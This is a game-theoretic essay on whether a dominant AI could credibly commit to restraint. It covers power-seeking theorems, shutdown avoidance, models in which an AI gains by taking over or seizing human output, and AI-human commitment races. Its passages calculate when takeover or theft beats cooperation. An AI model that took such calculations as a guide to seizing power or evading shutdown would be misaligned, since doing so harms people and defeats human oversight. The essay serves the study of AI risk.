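POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't influence. The factor in front keeps power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can stay put or move permanently to one other state, the power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

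The main results come from a symmetry argument. Suppose an agent can end up permanently in any of three states, one of which is shutdown. Any three different rewards can be assigned to these states in six ways, and shutdown has the highest reward in only two. So if the agent cares about its long-run average reward, avoiding shutdown is best under the other four. In general, when one set of options contains a relabelled copy of another, at least as many of the rearranged reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

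Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

### Why a leader's environment isn't fixed

A leader faces a one-player optimisation problem, but not a fixed environment. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and action. When people respond to an AI's commitment, what they do now also depends on what the AI has bound itself to do later. For instance, farmers decide whether to plant in spring based on what they expect to happen to the harvest.

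The running example shows this difference. The table gives the AI's payoff if people always produce, if they always withhold, and if they respond to its commitment.

| | Restraint | Seizure | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| People always produce | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| People always withhold | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| People respond to the commitment | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |

In the top two rows, people are a fixed part of the environment, and the last figure is the average of the other two. An average can't be higher than both numbers, so randomising never beats the best single action. Randomising does beat it in the bottom row, which no fixed environment could produce, because if restraint were worth 3 and seizure 2, an even mixture would be worth 2.5.

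Turner and colleagues consider only policies that don't randomise. This restriction does no harm in a Markov decision process, where at least one such policy is always optimal, but in the running example it would lower the AI's payoff by half a unit.

We can get a fixed environment back by treating each commitment as a single action and building people's response into its result. The proof that extra options can't hurt a leader did this, so its conclusion carries over. The symmetry argument doesn't carry over automatically, because people's responses determine which outcomes the AI can reach. The AI can commit to restraint and guarantee that people produce, but it can't get both seizure and production more than half the time, because people would stop producing if it seized more often. Swapping the rewards for those two outcomes therefore changes the problem, since the AI can guarantee only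 the first. The theorems might still hold for some response rules, but someone would have to check the symmetry in each case.

The argument has a bigger problem without commitment, because people then have to predict what the AI will do from what it wants. If we swap the payoff the AI gets from restraint with the one it gets from seizure, people will expect restraint and produce, so changing the reward function also changes the environment.

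*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns a reward r at each step and faces a 1 per cent chance per step that people shut it down for good. The AI can instead take over, with a one-off penalty C, and run undisturbed from the next step on. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying under human control is worth about 50r and taking over is worth 99r − C, so the AI gains by taking over unless C exceeds about 49r.

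In that calculation, people are part of the environment. Saklakov then lets them anticipate what the AI will do, and finds that there is no stable peace if the AI has nothing to lose by taking over, because people will try to shut it down first. If the AI could visibly bind itself never to take over, and people only wanted to shut it down because they feared it would, they would leave it running. That is worth 100r to the AI, which is more than it could get from a takeover in which it lost nothing.

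### Experiments with a frozen human

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo tried in 2022 to measure how the power of one agent affects another. In their simulations, a human agent first learns the best way to pursue each of many possible goals in a small world that it has to itself. They then freeze the human's behaviour, add an AI, and train it to do as well as it can against the frozen human. They train the human first because they assume that AIs will learn so much faster than people that people will hardly change while an AI learns.

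One of these worlds is a three-by-three grid, with 81 combinations of positions for the two agents. When the human and the AI always had the same goals, the human had the most power with the AI in the centre, where the AI had the most moves available, but when their goals were unrelated, the human had the most power with the AI stuck in a corner. Harris concludes in *Summary of the sequence* that agents whose final goals don't conflict still tend to compete over the means of achieving them, at least in the settings tested.

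In these experiments, the AI adapts to a human who never adapts to it, so in Stackelberg terms the AI is the follower. The human behaves as if the AI didn't exist, so the AI's environment is fixed and new options can't hurt it. The closest case in the running example is the one where the AI's power to seize is secret and it collects 4. The experiments are therefore evidence about an AI exploiting people who haven't reacted to it, but they provide little evidence about an AI whose position depends on how people react.

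### How much the theorems predict

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even if the assumptions of such theorems held, showing that power would help agents achieve many goals would not show that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

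He has several objections to Turner and colleagues in particular. One is that an AI could avoid shutdown without taking over. Another is a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the symmetry argument implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either adding a Dreamland is an easy way to make AIs safe, or counting states is a poor guide to what an AI will do.

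Thorstad's last objection is to the rearranged reward functions. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Rearranging his values would reverse this preference, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out a robber. Similarly, an AI that had learned reasonably good values from its training wouldn't be lucky to have escaped the rearranged ones.

The best reply I know of in this literature comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

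He agrees that we have to ask not only whether an AI has some incentive to seek power, but also how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be for it, what it would have to do along the way, and how good its best alternative is. But if an AI could take over very easily and by many routes, most of these questions would matter much less. Failure would be unlikely, and the AI could pick a route that didn't violate any scruples it had. It would then need only a weak reason to prefer having taken over to its best alternative. Tarsney's point about near-absolute power supports the same conclusion.

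Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI would be in this position if capabilities rose very fast. He doesn't think this is obvious, because such an AI would arrive in a world that already contained many other AIs only somewhat weaker.

This answers Thorstad's complaint that the theorems establish only a weak tendency, since even a weak tendency could be enough for an AI that strong. It doesn't address his point about where an AI's values come from. An AI that cared enough about people would see no value in taking over, however easy it was. Tarsney explicitly leaves open whether the goals of real AIs would be anything like random.

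Leadership also affects Carlsmith's comparison by improving the AI's best alternative to taking over. In the running example, an AI that can't commit gets 2, while one that can make mixed commitments gets 3.5. The first AI would do better with a takeover worth 3, but the second would not, as long as people believed its commitment.

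## The view that dominance makes promises hard to believe

A homebuyer can borrow a large sum from strangers because a court can take the house if she stops paying. The lenders trust her promise partly because someone else has power over her. A dominant AI would have no court above it, and if nobody could punish it for breaking its word, people would have one less reason to believe it. A Stackelberg leader needs others to believe its commitments, so the strength that seemed to make the AI a natural leader could prevent it from leading.

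In the running example, if an AI can revise its choice after people have acted, it in effect moves last. Whatever people have done, it gets more by seizing, so they withhold and it gets 2, the same as when both sides chose at the same time.

Now suppose people can make the AI lose 1.5 whenever it seizes what they have produced. Seizing then brings it 2.5 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it gets from restraint, so people can safely produce. Their power to hurt the AI raises its payoff from 2 to 3, and they never have to use it. If the AI then gained the option of escaping the penalty, and people knew, they could no longer safely produce, and the extra option would leave the AI worse off, with a payoff of 2 again.

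### Plans that stop being best

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The plan that is best beforehand is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that the problem can arise even for a government that wants only what is good for its citizens. The paper was one of two that won them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

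One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would rather nobody built houses there, but if people build them anyway, it will pay for dams and levees to protect them. If people were sure it would never build the dams, they would live elsewhere. Because they know it will, they build there and the government pays. Patents are closer to the running example. Once an invention exists, society gains by letting everyone copy it. A government that decided each case on that basis would never protect a patent, and inventors would have little reason to invent.

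In the general version there are two periods. The government chooses policies π1 and π2, people make choices x1 and x2, and W measures how well society does. People look ahead, so their first choice depends on both policies, x1 = X1(π1, π2), and their second choice, X2, depends on x1 as well as on the policies. By the time the government settles π2, x1 has already happened. A government that simply does what is best at that point leaves out one effect of its later policy:

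(∂W/∂x1 + ∂W/∂x2 · ∂X2/∂x1) · ∂X1/∂π2.

The last factor is how much people's early choice (in the running example, whether to produce) changes when they expect a different later policy. The bracket is how much that choice matters. Unless one of them is zero, doing what is best at each moment gives a worse result than the best plan.

Kydland and Prescott's main case is inflation. They take a common model of the time, in which unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected:

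u = u* + λ(e − i),

where u is unemployment, u* its natural rate, i inflation, e expected inflation and λ a positive number. To put invented numbers on it, let λ be 1 and suppose the government wants to keep u + i²/4 as low as possible. If people expect stable prices, a little inflation lowers unemployment at almost no cost, so the government allows it. The temptation disappears only at i = 2, where the harm from a further small rise equals the gain. People work this out and expect 2 per cent. Unemployment ends up exactly where it would have been with stable prices, and the country has 2 per cent inflation as well.

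A very intelligent AI might not avoid this problem just by foreseeing it. The government in Kydland and Prescott's model does foresee it. They say that the fault is "not due to myopia", because the government weighs the effects of each decision on the whole future. But nothing makes it take account later of expectations that people have already acted on. They also remark that the policymaker is the dominant player in this game, and that a dominant player's best plan for the whole future is one it will later want to abandon.

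Good intentions don't solve the problem either, since the government in the model has them. An AI that valued keeping its word for its own sake would be different, because it would no longer get a payoff of 4 from breaking its promise and seizing from productive people. But people would believe its promise only if they knew that it valued keeping its word.

### A king who could not borrow

Seventeenth-century England had a ruler in roughly this position. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, ask what prevents a state, which is better at violence than its subjects, from taking everything they have. A ruler can build a record of responsible behaviour or accept rules that leave no room to misbehave. North and Weingast say that building a record has very seldom worked.

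The Stuart kings, who came to the throne in 1603, regularly spent more than they collected. In 1617, for example, the Crown took in £450,000 and spent £486,000. It couldn't borrow the difference on terms it was willing to accept, so it used threats to get loans. In 1604–5 it raised £111,891 this way, nominally for one year, and still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609. It raised just under £100,000 more in 1617 and didn't repay it until 1628. In 1640 it seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had put in the Tower of London for safety.

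The Crown broke other promises too. James I sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number. He then sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220.

Nobody could hold the king to a contract. He could dismiss judges who ruled against him, issue rules without Parliament, and take disputes to his own court, the Star Chamber, until Parliament abolished it in 1641. North and Weingast point out that he had a strong incentive to protect his credit, since he would want to borrow again. But wars were frequent and increasingly expensive, and a king who might lose his throne cared much more about money now than about loans ten years later.

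In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament's supporters removed James II and gave the crown to William and Mary on new terms. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of loans or raise new taxes. It could no longer dismiss judges at will, and Parliament gained the right to audit its spending. Parliament represented the wealthy, who did not want the government to default on them. Its threat to dethrone a king was believable because its side had already dethroned two. In return for these limits, Parliament gave the Crown enough tax revenue to live on, which removed much of the motive for breaking promises.

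Between 1688 and 1697, government borrowing grew more than tenfold, and William could fight a major war against France. North and Weingast argue that the king could raise more money because he had less power.

North and Weingast think the earlier opposition to the Stuarts would probably have failed if English kings had kept a standing army, as the French and Spanish kings did. A dominant AI would be more like a king with an army, which weakens the parallel between England and AI and favours the pessimists.

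An AI that wanted the benefits of the English settlement could try dividing authority within itself, so that separate systems had to agree before it seized anything. This would protect people only if at least one of those systems stood to lose from the seizure. Parliament had reason to refuse seizures, but copies of an AI that shared its goals would all agree to them.

### What lenders thought after 1688

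Later historians have disputed much of this account. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, a reply with the same title as the work it answers, Sussman and Yafeh find that the risk premium on British government debt stayed high after 1688 and even rose in the following decades. This premium is the extra interest lenders demand for the risk of not being repaid. For much of the eighteenth century, interest rates rose and fell with wars and political instability.

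Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, reports two further objections, that the most important reforms came gradually, before the Revolution, and that the enforcement of property rights didn't improve sharply after it. Cox still thinks the Revolution was a turning point, but credits a different set of constitutional reforms. *1688 and all that* suggests instead that the demands of war and of Britain's growing role in the world drove changes in finance and administration, and that these changes did more than the events of 1688.

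The tenfold rise in borrowing is consistent with the high risk premium. A government that needs money for a war and has new taxes to pay the interest may borrow far more without convincing lenders that it is safe. A high premium doesn't prove that lenders expected the government to cheat. They may have feared that it would lose a war and that its successor would refuse to pay.

The objections weaken the claim that a new constitution quickly made the government's promises credible. The Stuarts' forced loans and late repayments are still evidence that lenders struggle to trust a ruler whom nobody can hold to his promises, and this is the part of the argument that matters most for an AI with nobody above it. But the evidence comes from one country and one dynasty, and Stuart finances had other problems besides a lack of trust.

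### A superintelligence that taxes

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion from the economics of strong rulers. He imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants something people own, such as zinc for making paperclips. It can buy the zinc or steal it. He then weakens people's position step by step.

At first people can punish theft. If they would lose less by punishing the AI and recovering the zinc than they lost to the theft, they will do it, and the AI prefers to pay the market price. If they would lose more, they won't punish the theft, so the AI steals. People can therefore have a commitment problem too. If they could bind themselves to punish every theft, however much they lost by doing so, they would deter thefts that they can't deter now.

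Next, Thompson supposes the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People whose zinc it steals can move some of their production to a rival's territory, so the AI has a reason to take only a little and leave them enough to make staying worthwhile. The threat to leave works only if the rival would take less. Thompson suggests it might if it had less use for zinc or was kinder. If the rivals agreed to take everything, people would have nowhere to go.

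In the third version, the AI has no serious rivals and people can't leave. It might still leave people something, because those who lose everything have little reason to keep working. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler secure enough to rob the same people every year gains more by taxing them.

Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything at once. Let T be what it gets each period from a tax that leaves people a reason to work, and let s be what it can get each period after it has once taken everything. Its patience, d, is the value to it today of one unit next period, and lies between 0 and 1. Taxing for ever is worth

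T + dT + d²T + … = T/(1 − d).

Stealing is worth S now and s in every later period:

S + ds/(1 − d).

The AI prefers to tax if the first is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − d gives T ≥ S − dS + ds, which is the same as

d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right-hand side is what the AI gives up today by taxing instead of stealing. On the left, S − s is how far its takings fall after a theft. If S is 10, T is 4 and s is 1, the condition is 9d ≥ 6, so d must be at least 2/3. At exactly 2/3, taxing and stealing are each worth 12. At 0.9, taxing is worth 40 and stealing is worth 19.

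The same formula shows when reputation could replace commitment in the running example. Suppose the game repeats forever, and people produce until the AI first seizes, then withhold for good. The AI gets 4 once by seizing, 3 in each round of restraint, and 2 in each round after people stop producing, so it holds back if d is at least 1/2. Reputation is less suited to the half-and-half commitment that would bring the AI 3.5, because when the AI seizes, people can't easily tell whether it broke its promise or seized because of the random draw.

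### How patient would it be?

Thompson expects such an AI to be very patient, because software has no natural lifespan. But the behaviour of North and Weingast's kings depended on how likely they were to keep the throne, which suggests that an AI's chance of staying in power matters too. If an AI has a d of 0.9 but also a 30 per cent chance each period of being overthrown, next period's takings are worth only 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, of today's. That is below 2/3, so in the example it would steal.

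One argument is that a dominant AI would be easier to trust than one still competing for dominance, because an AI with no rivals has the least to fear.

Reputation also works only if there is no known last round. Suppose both sides know that the running example will end after 100 rounds. In the last round the AI has no reputation left to protect, so it will seize, and people will withhold. Nothing it does in round 99 can change that, so it will seize then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If nobody knows when the end will come, cooperation can survive, but the chance that each round is the last lowers d, just as the risk of overthrow does.

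### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last version, the AI has only one chance to deal with people, so it has no reason to leave them anything. But it can't steal zinc that nobody has made, so people can choose to produce only what they need to live on and offer to make more if the AI pays first.

The AI could also ignore them and use its resources elsewhere. If it values the zinc at 6 and the alternative at 4, it will pay in advance as long as a unit of zinc delivered later is worth at least 4/6, or 2/3, of a unit now. People then deliver, because the AI would otherwise take what little they have. Thompson calls this his bleakest case, but in his model, people dealing with a patient enough AI get the full price for their zinc, which is better than they do under taxation.

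Paying first avoids this problem because people no longer have to trust the AI's promise, but it works only if they can keep the payment. Thompson's model doesn't let the AI take the payment back, whereas a very strong AI could presumably repossess machines or money. It would therefore have to pay in something it couldn't recover, such as food that people eat or the recipe for a vaccine.

### If it no longer needs people

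All these protections, apart from the threat of punishment, depend on the AI wanting what people make. Thompson defends this assumption with the principle of comparative advantage. Even an AI that is better than people at everything has limited computing power, so it may do better to use that power on engineering problems that people can't solve and leave the zinc to them.

This shows that human work could be worth something to the AI, but not that it is worth more than the land, energy and materials that people use up. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but farmers had better uses for the fields that grew the horses' feed.

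The danger is that s, the amount the AI gets per period after a theft, could rise. Suppose the AI can build machines to replace some of the people it has ruined, so that s rises from 1 to 3. With S and T unchanged, d must now be at least 6/7 instead of 2/3. If s rises to 4, the AI gets as much per period after a theft as it does from taxing, and no d below 1 is enough. If s rises above 4, a patient AI has even more reason to steal, because it gives more weight to what the machines will bring in later. Thompson assumes that T is larger than s, but this needs a separate argument for an AI that can automate most human work.

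The behaviour of medieval kings fits this worry. According to North and Weingast, they mostly honoured their debts, but several large defaults came when a second, larger source of money appeared. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were lending on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France confiscated the wealth of the Templars in similar circumstances.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a by-product, for example by polluting. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, but they would need to have something it wanted, and he has already assumed that it needs nothing from them.

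His standard for avoiding catastrophe is also low. Under taxation, people get nothing in return for what the AI takes. He says the same reasoning would apply to an AI that enslaved people, which would give them food, health care and education to the extent that this raised their output.

### Why wanting to commit isn't enough

Thompson adds that a misaligned AI might choose to limit its own power. Rulers have sometimes done this so that their subjects would invest more. An AI could announce a fixed tax schedule, a hard cap on its share or a fair procedure before it took anything. If people believed the announcement, they would make more zinc, and the AI could end up richer.

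In the running example, the AI would also want to make a binding promise, since commitment raises its payoff from 2 to at least 3. But wanting to make one doesn't mean it can. After 1688, a king who ignored the limits on his power risked losing his throne. Thompson doesn't say what would similarly enforce a promise made by an AI with no equal.

A cap could increase the AI's temptation to steal. If people trust the cap, they build more mines and hold larger stocks, which gives the AI more to take. Suppose the cap raises the tax from 4 to 6 a period, but also raises what the AI could take at once from 10 to 20. With s still at 1, d must now be at least 14/19, or about 0.74, instead of 2/3. An AI with a d of 0.7 could have kept to the old tax without any cap, but it would break the new promise as soon as the stocks had grown. People who understood this wouldn't build them up.

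Outside enforcement would solve the problem. The AI could leave something valuable with people who would destroy it if the AI broke its word, as a tenant leaves a deposit. In the running example, a deposit worth 1.5 is enough. But a deposit only works if the AI can't take it back, and the more completely an AI dominates, the fewer places are beyond its reach.

A dominant AI might also rewrite itself so that it could no longer want to seize anything. This would need no outside enforcer, and it is the best reply I can see to the argument that dominance makes promises hard to believe, provided that the change is permanent and people can verify it.

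### Bargains with a party that is growing stronger

The argument so far concerns an AI that is already dominant. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers an earlier stage, when AIs are about as powerful as people, and argues that commitment problems between AIs and people would be especially likely.

He starts from a standard model of war, in which two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1 and fighting destroys part of it. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20 per cent of the pot, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, from fighting. Any split that gives both sides more than 0.4 is better for both than war, so it is puzzling that wars happen.

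One explanation is that a peaceful bargain may not last when one side is becoming stronger. Suppose people and AIs share a pot worth 1 a year for ten years. A war now would destroy a fifth of the total and give the winner the rest, and each side has an even chance of winning. People can therefore expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 10, or 4, from fighting, while splitting the pot equally every year would give each side 5.

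Now suppose that after the first year the AIs' chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent. From then on they can expect 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72 a year, from fighting, so they won't accept less. That leaves people with at most 0.28 a year for nine years, or 2.52. Even if the AIs give them the whole pot in the first year, people get only 3.52 in total, less than the 4 they can expect from fighting now. So people fight now, and each side expects 4 instead of the 5 it would get from an equal split. The AIs would gain by binding themselves to that split, but they can't, because they will be strong enough to demand more after the first year.

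Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AIs' power to shift like this: AIs improve steadily with more data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they may come to improve themselves. Sudden gains are the most dangerous, because when power shifts gradually the sides may be able to keep adjusting the bargain. Some of the terms they would bargain over would also shift power. For example, an AI would become weaker by accepting an off-switch and stronger if people let it improve itself.

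He counts a lack of "focal points" as a second commitment problem. Enemies often limit a war by keeping to lines that both can recognise, such as a coast or the difference between soldiers and civilians. AIs may have no territory or civilians, so they may have no obvious line to respect. This problem is rather different from the first, because in the game he uses, neither side gains by breaking a limit that it expects the other to keep. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.3 if it alone fights without limits. The difficulty is agreeing on a limit, and in that game a side that visibly committed to a limited war first would get what it wanted.

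Goldstein's remedies include capping the growth of AI capabilities, giving AIs their own territory and letting them take part in democratic politics. He explicitly excludes AIs far stronger than people, which he thinks would have as little need to bargain as a person stepping on an anthill. His argument therefore has little bearing on whether people would believe a dominant AI. It is more relevant to how an AI becomes dominant, and to whether people would let it become dominant because of a promise about what it would do afterwards.

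### When a partial promise is worse than none

An AI might be able to bind itself in some respects but not others. Bizzotto and colleagues show how this can go wrong in a version of Stackelberg's duopoly where each additional unit costs less to make than the one before. The leader produces x, the follower produces y, and the leader earns x − xy − 0.6x². The follower's best response is to produce (1 − x)/1.2, or nothing if x is 1 or more.

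If the leader can commit to any quantity, she chooses 1, drives the follower out, and earns 0.40. If she can't commit, both firms produce 5/11 and she earns about 0.124.

Partial commitment can help the leader. Suppose she can bind herself either to produce at least 3/2 or to produce less than 3/2. If she chooses the first, the follower stays out. She would then like to produce less than 3/2 but can't, so she produces exactly 3/2 and earns 0.15.

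Now suppose she must choose between two other restrictions. The first limits her to quantities above 1/8 and up to 1/3, and the second limits her to all other quantities. Under the first, she produces 1/3 and earns about 0.081. The second still allows 5/11, so it ought to be worth 0.124 to her.

But the follower may expect her to produce only 1/8, in which case he produces about 0.73. Her best response would be about 0.23, which she has ruled out. Of the quantities she has left, 1/8 is the best, so the follower's expectation is correct, and she earns about 0.024. A leader who expects this will choose the band and earn 0.081, less than she would have earned without any power to commit.

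This can happen only if she has to choose one of the two restrictions. If she could decline both, the firms would play the ordinary simultaneous game, where the only equilibrium gives her 0.124. It also depends on the follower's pessimism, because if he expected 5/11, she would get 0.124 even under the second restriction.

An AI might be unable to decline if its designers, or a law passed before it became dominant, had already removed some of its options. Suppose it could not tax people but could still trade with them or take everything. In Thompson's model, trade brings the AI less each period than it can get even after a theft has ruined people, so without the tax it would steal however patient it was. With the earlier numbers and a d of 0.9, the ban on taxing would reduce the AI's payoff from 40 to 19, and people would lose everything instead of a part.

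## The view that humans or other AIs could hold the lead

If a dominant AI can't bind itself, people or a weaker AI might commit first, which would make the dominant AI the follower. On this view, the lead goes to whichever side commits first and makes sure the other knows, even if that side is less capable.

### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. In the version below, an AI drives one car and people drive the other, and the AI's payoff is listed first.

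| | People swerve | People drive straight |
|---|---|---|
| **AI swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **AI drives straight** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the two sides choose at the same time, the game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one side swerves and the other doesn't. In the third, each side swerves with probability 2/3, they crash one time in nine, and each gets about 2.67 on average.

Now suppose people pull off their steering wheel and throw it out of the window in full view of the AI. The AI can get 2 by swerving or 0 by crashing, so it swerves and people get 4. Even if the AI thinks a thousand times faster than they do and is a far better driver, swerving is still its best option.

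Being good at prediction can even weaken an AI's position. If an AI always knows what people have committed to and always picks its best response, people playing Chicken against it can safely throw out the steering wheel, because they know it will notice and swerve. They would be much more reluctant to do this against a driver who might not notice. A perfect predictor that best-responds to every commitment is therefore a follower, however intelligent it is.

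### Racing to commit

Kokotajlo, in *The Commitment Races problem*, expects agents who judge actions only by their consequences to race each other for the lead. He calls such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and not retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats themselves. Concern for reputation usually discourages giving in, since a child who hands over his lunch money can expect more bullying, but it may not when the stakes are high enough.

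Coming first, in his sense, depends on what each agent knows when it chooses, not on the date of the commitment. Agents learn about one another while making their own choices, and each gives way to the commitments it knows about when it chooses. A commitment made last year has no effect on someone who binds himself today without having heard of it. This may favour people, because an AI trained on human writing learns about human laws and threats long before it can bind itself to anything.

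Racing is a problem because agents commit before they have thought enough. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. These two formulas for a fair split can give different answers. Years later the AIs meet, each makes a demand it considers reasonable, and they end up in all-out war.

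Both would have done better to think for longer, but each had a reason to hurry, because it could influence only those who hadn't yet committed. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets. He asks us to imagine how badly that would have gone if she could have bound herself to it. He holds these views tentatively and says he isn't certain the problem is a big one.

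### Committing before looking

The 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) disputes the need to hurry. Its author argues that another agent's commitment can't influence you until you look at it, so you can take as long as you like to decide, provided you finish before you look.

In the essay's example, two sides divide a pie, and each commits to a share without seeing the other's commitment. If both commit to 49 per cent, there is no conflict. If both want 51 per cent, each follows a punishment rule, under which it destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus another half a point for every point its own share falls short of 51.

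Suppose each side takes half of the pie. Each first loses 1 point, which leaves it with 49. Each is now 2 points short of its target, so it destroys another point of the other's share. This continues until the shares settle at 47, where each side is 4 points short and has lost 2 more points because of these shortfalls. Together they have lost 6 per cent of the pie, which is much better than a war.

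The half-point penalties are meant to discourage greed. Without them, a side could claim 70 per cent, hoping the other had asked for only 30, and still get 49 if it guessed wrong. The penalties cut that to at most 38.5, because a victim left with 30 is 21 points short and destroys a further 10.5.

The author soon became less confident, and on 13 April 2025 put the chance that the solution works at 75 per cent, because an agent might imagine the other side accurately enough to be influenced before it had finished committing. Three days later the author described a potentially fatal flaw. Some opponents may have become "rocks", meaning that they have issued an ultimatum and made themselves unable to back down. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, saying that it will give in to any opponent that became a rock without knowing about the exception. This saves the agent from pointless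 fights and can't encourage anyone to become a rock. But if agents add the exception, rocks get what they demand after all, and agents may again have a reason to race to commit first.

A commenter on the essay argued that refusing a rock's offer still punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, and so makes such decisions rarer. The author thought this might be the better explanation of why races would end fairly, but by then was less sure that they would.

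The essay is about superintelligences bargaining with each other. When a commenter asked why a superintelligence would bargain with humanity, the author agreed that it would simply take what it wanted. That is reasonable if the AI has nearly absolute power, but the AI in the running example can't take what people haven't produced.

An AI that has learnt much of what it knows from the people it is dealing with would also find it difficult to commit before learning about their commitments. It could instead act on whatever policy it would have chosen before it learnt about them. Decision theorists call such an agent updateless. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, so it is another way of joining the commitment race.

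### Why the strong side might want to follow

In Chicken, each side wants to lead. In some conflicts, though, the stronger side does better by following.

Consider two sides competing for a prize that only one can win. The strong side spends x and the weak side spends y. Neither gets its money back, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. The prize is worth 2 to the strong side and 1 to the weak side, so their payoffs are

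strong: 2x/(x + y) − x

weak: y/(x + y) − y.

If they choose at the same time, each side spends up to the point where one more unit brings in exactly one unit. That means 2y/(x + y)² = 1 for the strong side and x/(x + y)² = 1 for the weak side. Together these give x = 2y, so x = 4/9 and y = 2/9.

If the strong side leads, the weak side's best response is y = √x − x. The strong side's payoff is then 2√x − x, which is highest at x = 1, where the weak side gives up. If the weak side leads, the strong side's best response is x = √(2y) − y. The weak side's payoff is then √(y/2) − y, which is highest at y = 1/8, and the strong side replies with 3/8.

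| | Strong side spends | Weak side spends | Strong side's payoff | Weak side's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They move together | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.889 | 0.111 |
| Strong side leads | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weak side leads | 0.375 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.125 |

Both sides do best when the weak side leads. By visibly spending little, it avoids an expensive fight and lets the strong side spend less too. If the strong side leads, it has to spend more than twice as much as it would if both moved at the same time, because it is trying to scare the weak side off.

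This finding goes back to *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Baik and Shogren, 2008), a comment that first appeared in 1992, and to Leininger's work in 1993. Both let the players choose when to move. In the example, the weak side does better by moving early whatever the strong side does. The strong side can work this out, so it waits and gets 1.125 instead of 0.889. According to *More on more efficient rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests* (1994), Leininger also showed that the two sides spend less in total this way than if they move at the same time, which in the example means 0.5 instead of 0.667.

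There is some evidence that people behave like this. In *Favorites and Underdogs*, Shogren and Baik (1992) ran an experiment in which favourites who moved first spent more than they would in the simultaneous equilibrium, and underdogs often chose their best response. In *Endogenous Timing in Three-Player Tullock Contests*, Baik, Lee and Lee (2022) cite a later experiment and a study of track and field events at the 1992 Olympics as support for the prediction that the underdog moves first.

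The arrangement can break down when a third player joins. Baik, Lee and Lee find that if three players are only moderately unequal, all of them choose to move early. Waiting would not make the other two hold back, because they would still be competing with each other. A dominant AI might therefore let people lead if it faced only them, but not if another AI of similar strength were competing for the same prize.

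The weak side's lead also depends on the strong side looking at the weak side's move. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) shows that if looking has any cost for the follower, leading brings no advantage in contests like this one. If the strong side can work out that the weak side will spend 1/8, it has no reason to look. But if the strong side isn't looking, the weak side would rather spend about 0.24. The only equilibrium left is the one where both sides move simultaneously.

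So an AI that is very good at predicting what people will do may have little reason to check what they have done, and if it doesn't check, their commitment won't affect what it does. Morgan and Várdy find that the leader keeps the advantage if looking is easy enough and shows the follower something it couldn't have worked out. For example, a long jumper who watches her rival learns how far the rival jumped.

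### What a follower can lose

Extra options can again harm an AI that follows. Suppose the AI's car in Chicken can't turn at first. People know this, so they swerve and the AI gets 4. Then engineers fit its car with a steering wheel. If people can commit first, they now throw out their own wheel, and the AI swerves and gets 2. If the AI could commit first, the wheel wouldn't harm it, because it could still commit to driving straight.

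The proof that extra options can't hurt a leader doesn't apply if humans or other AIs lead, because the dominant AI would then be responding to their commitment. A new option can change that AI's best response, and a leader who foresees this may commit to something else that leaves the AI worse off.

The AI can protect itself by committing to a reaction rule, which specifies how it will respond to anything people might do. "I will drive straight even if you throw out your wheel" is a reaction rule. If people hear about it in time, they will keep their wheel and swerve.

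In the contest, the strong side could gain a lot from a reaction rule. It could bind itself to spend 1 if the weak side spends anything, and almost nothing otherwise. The weak side would then be worse off spending any amount, so it would spend nothing, and the strong side would get nearly 2 instead of 1.125.

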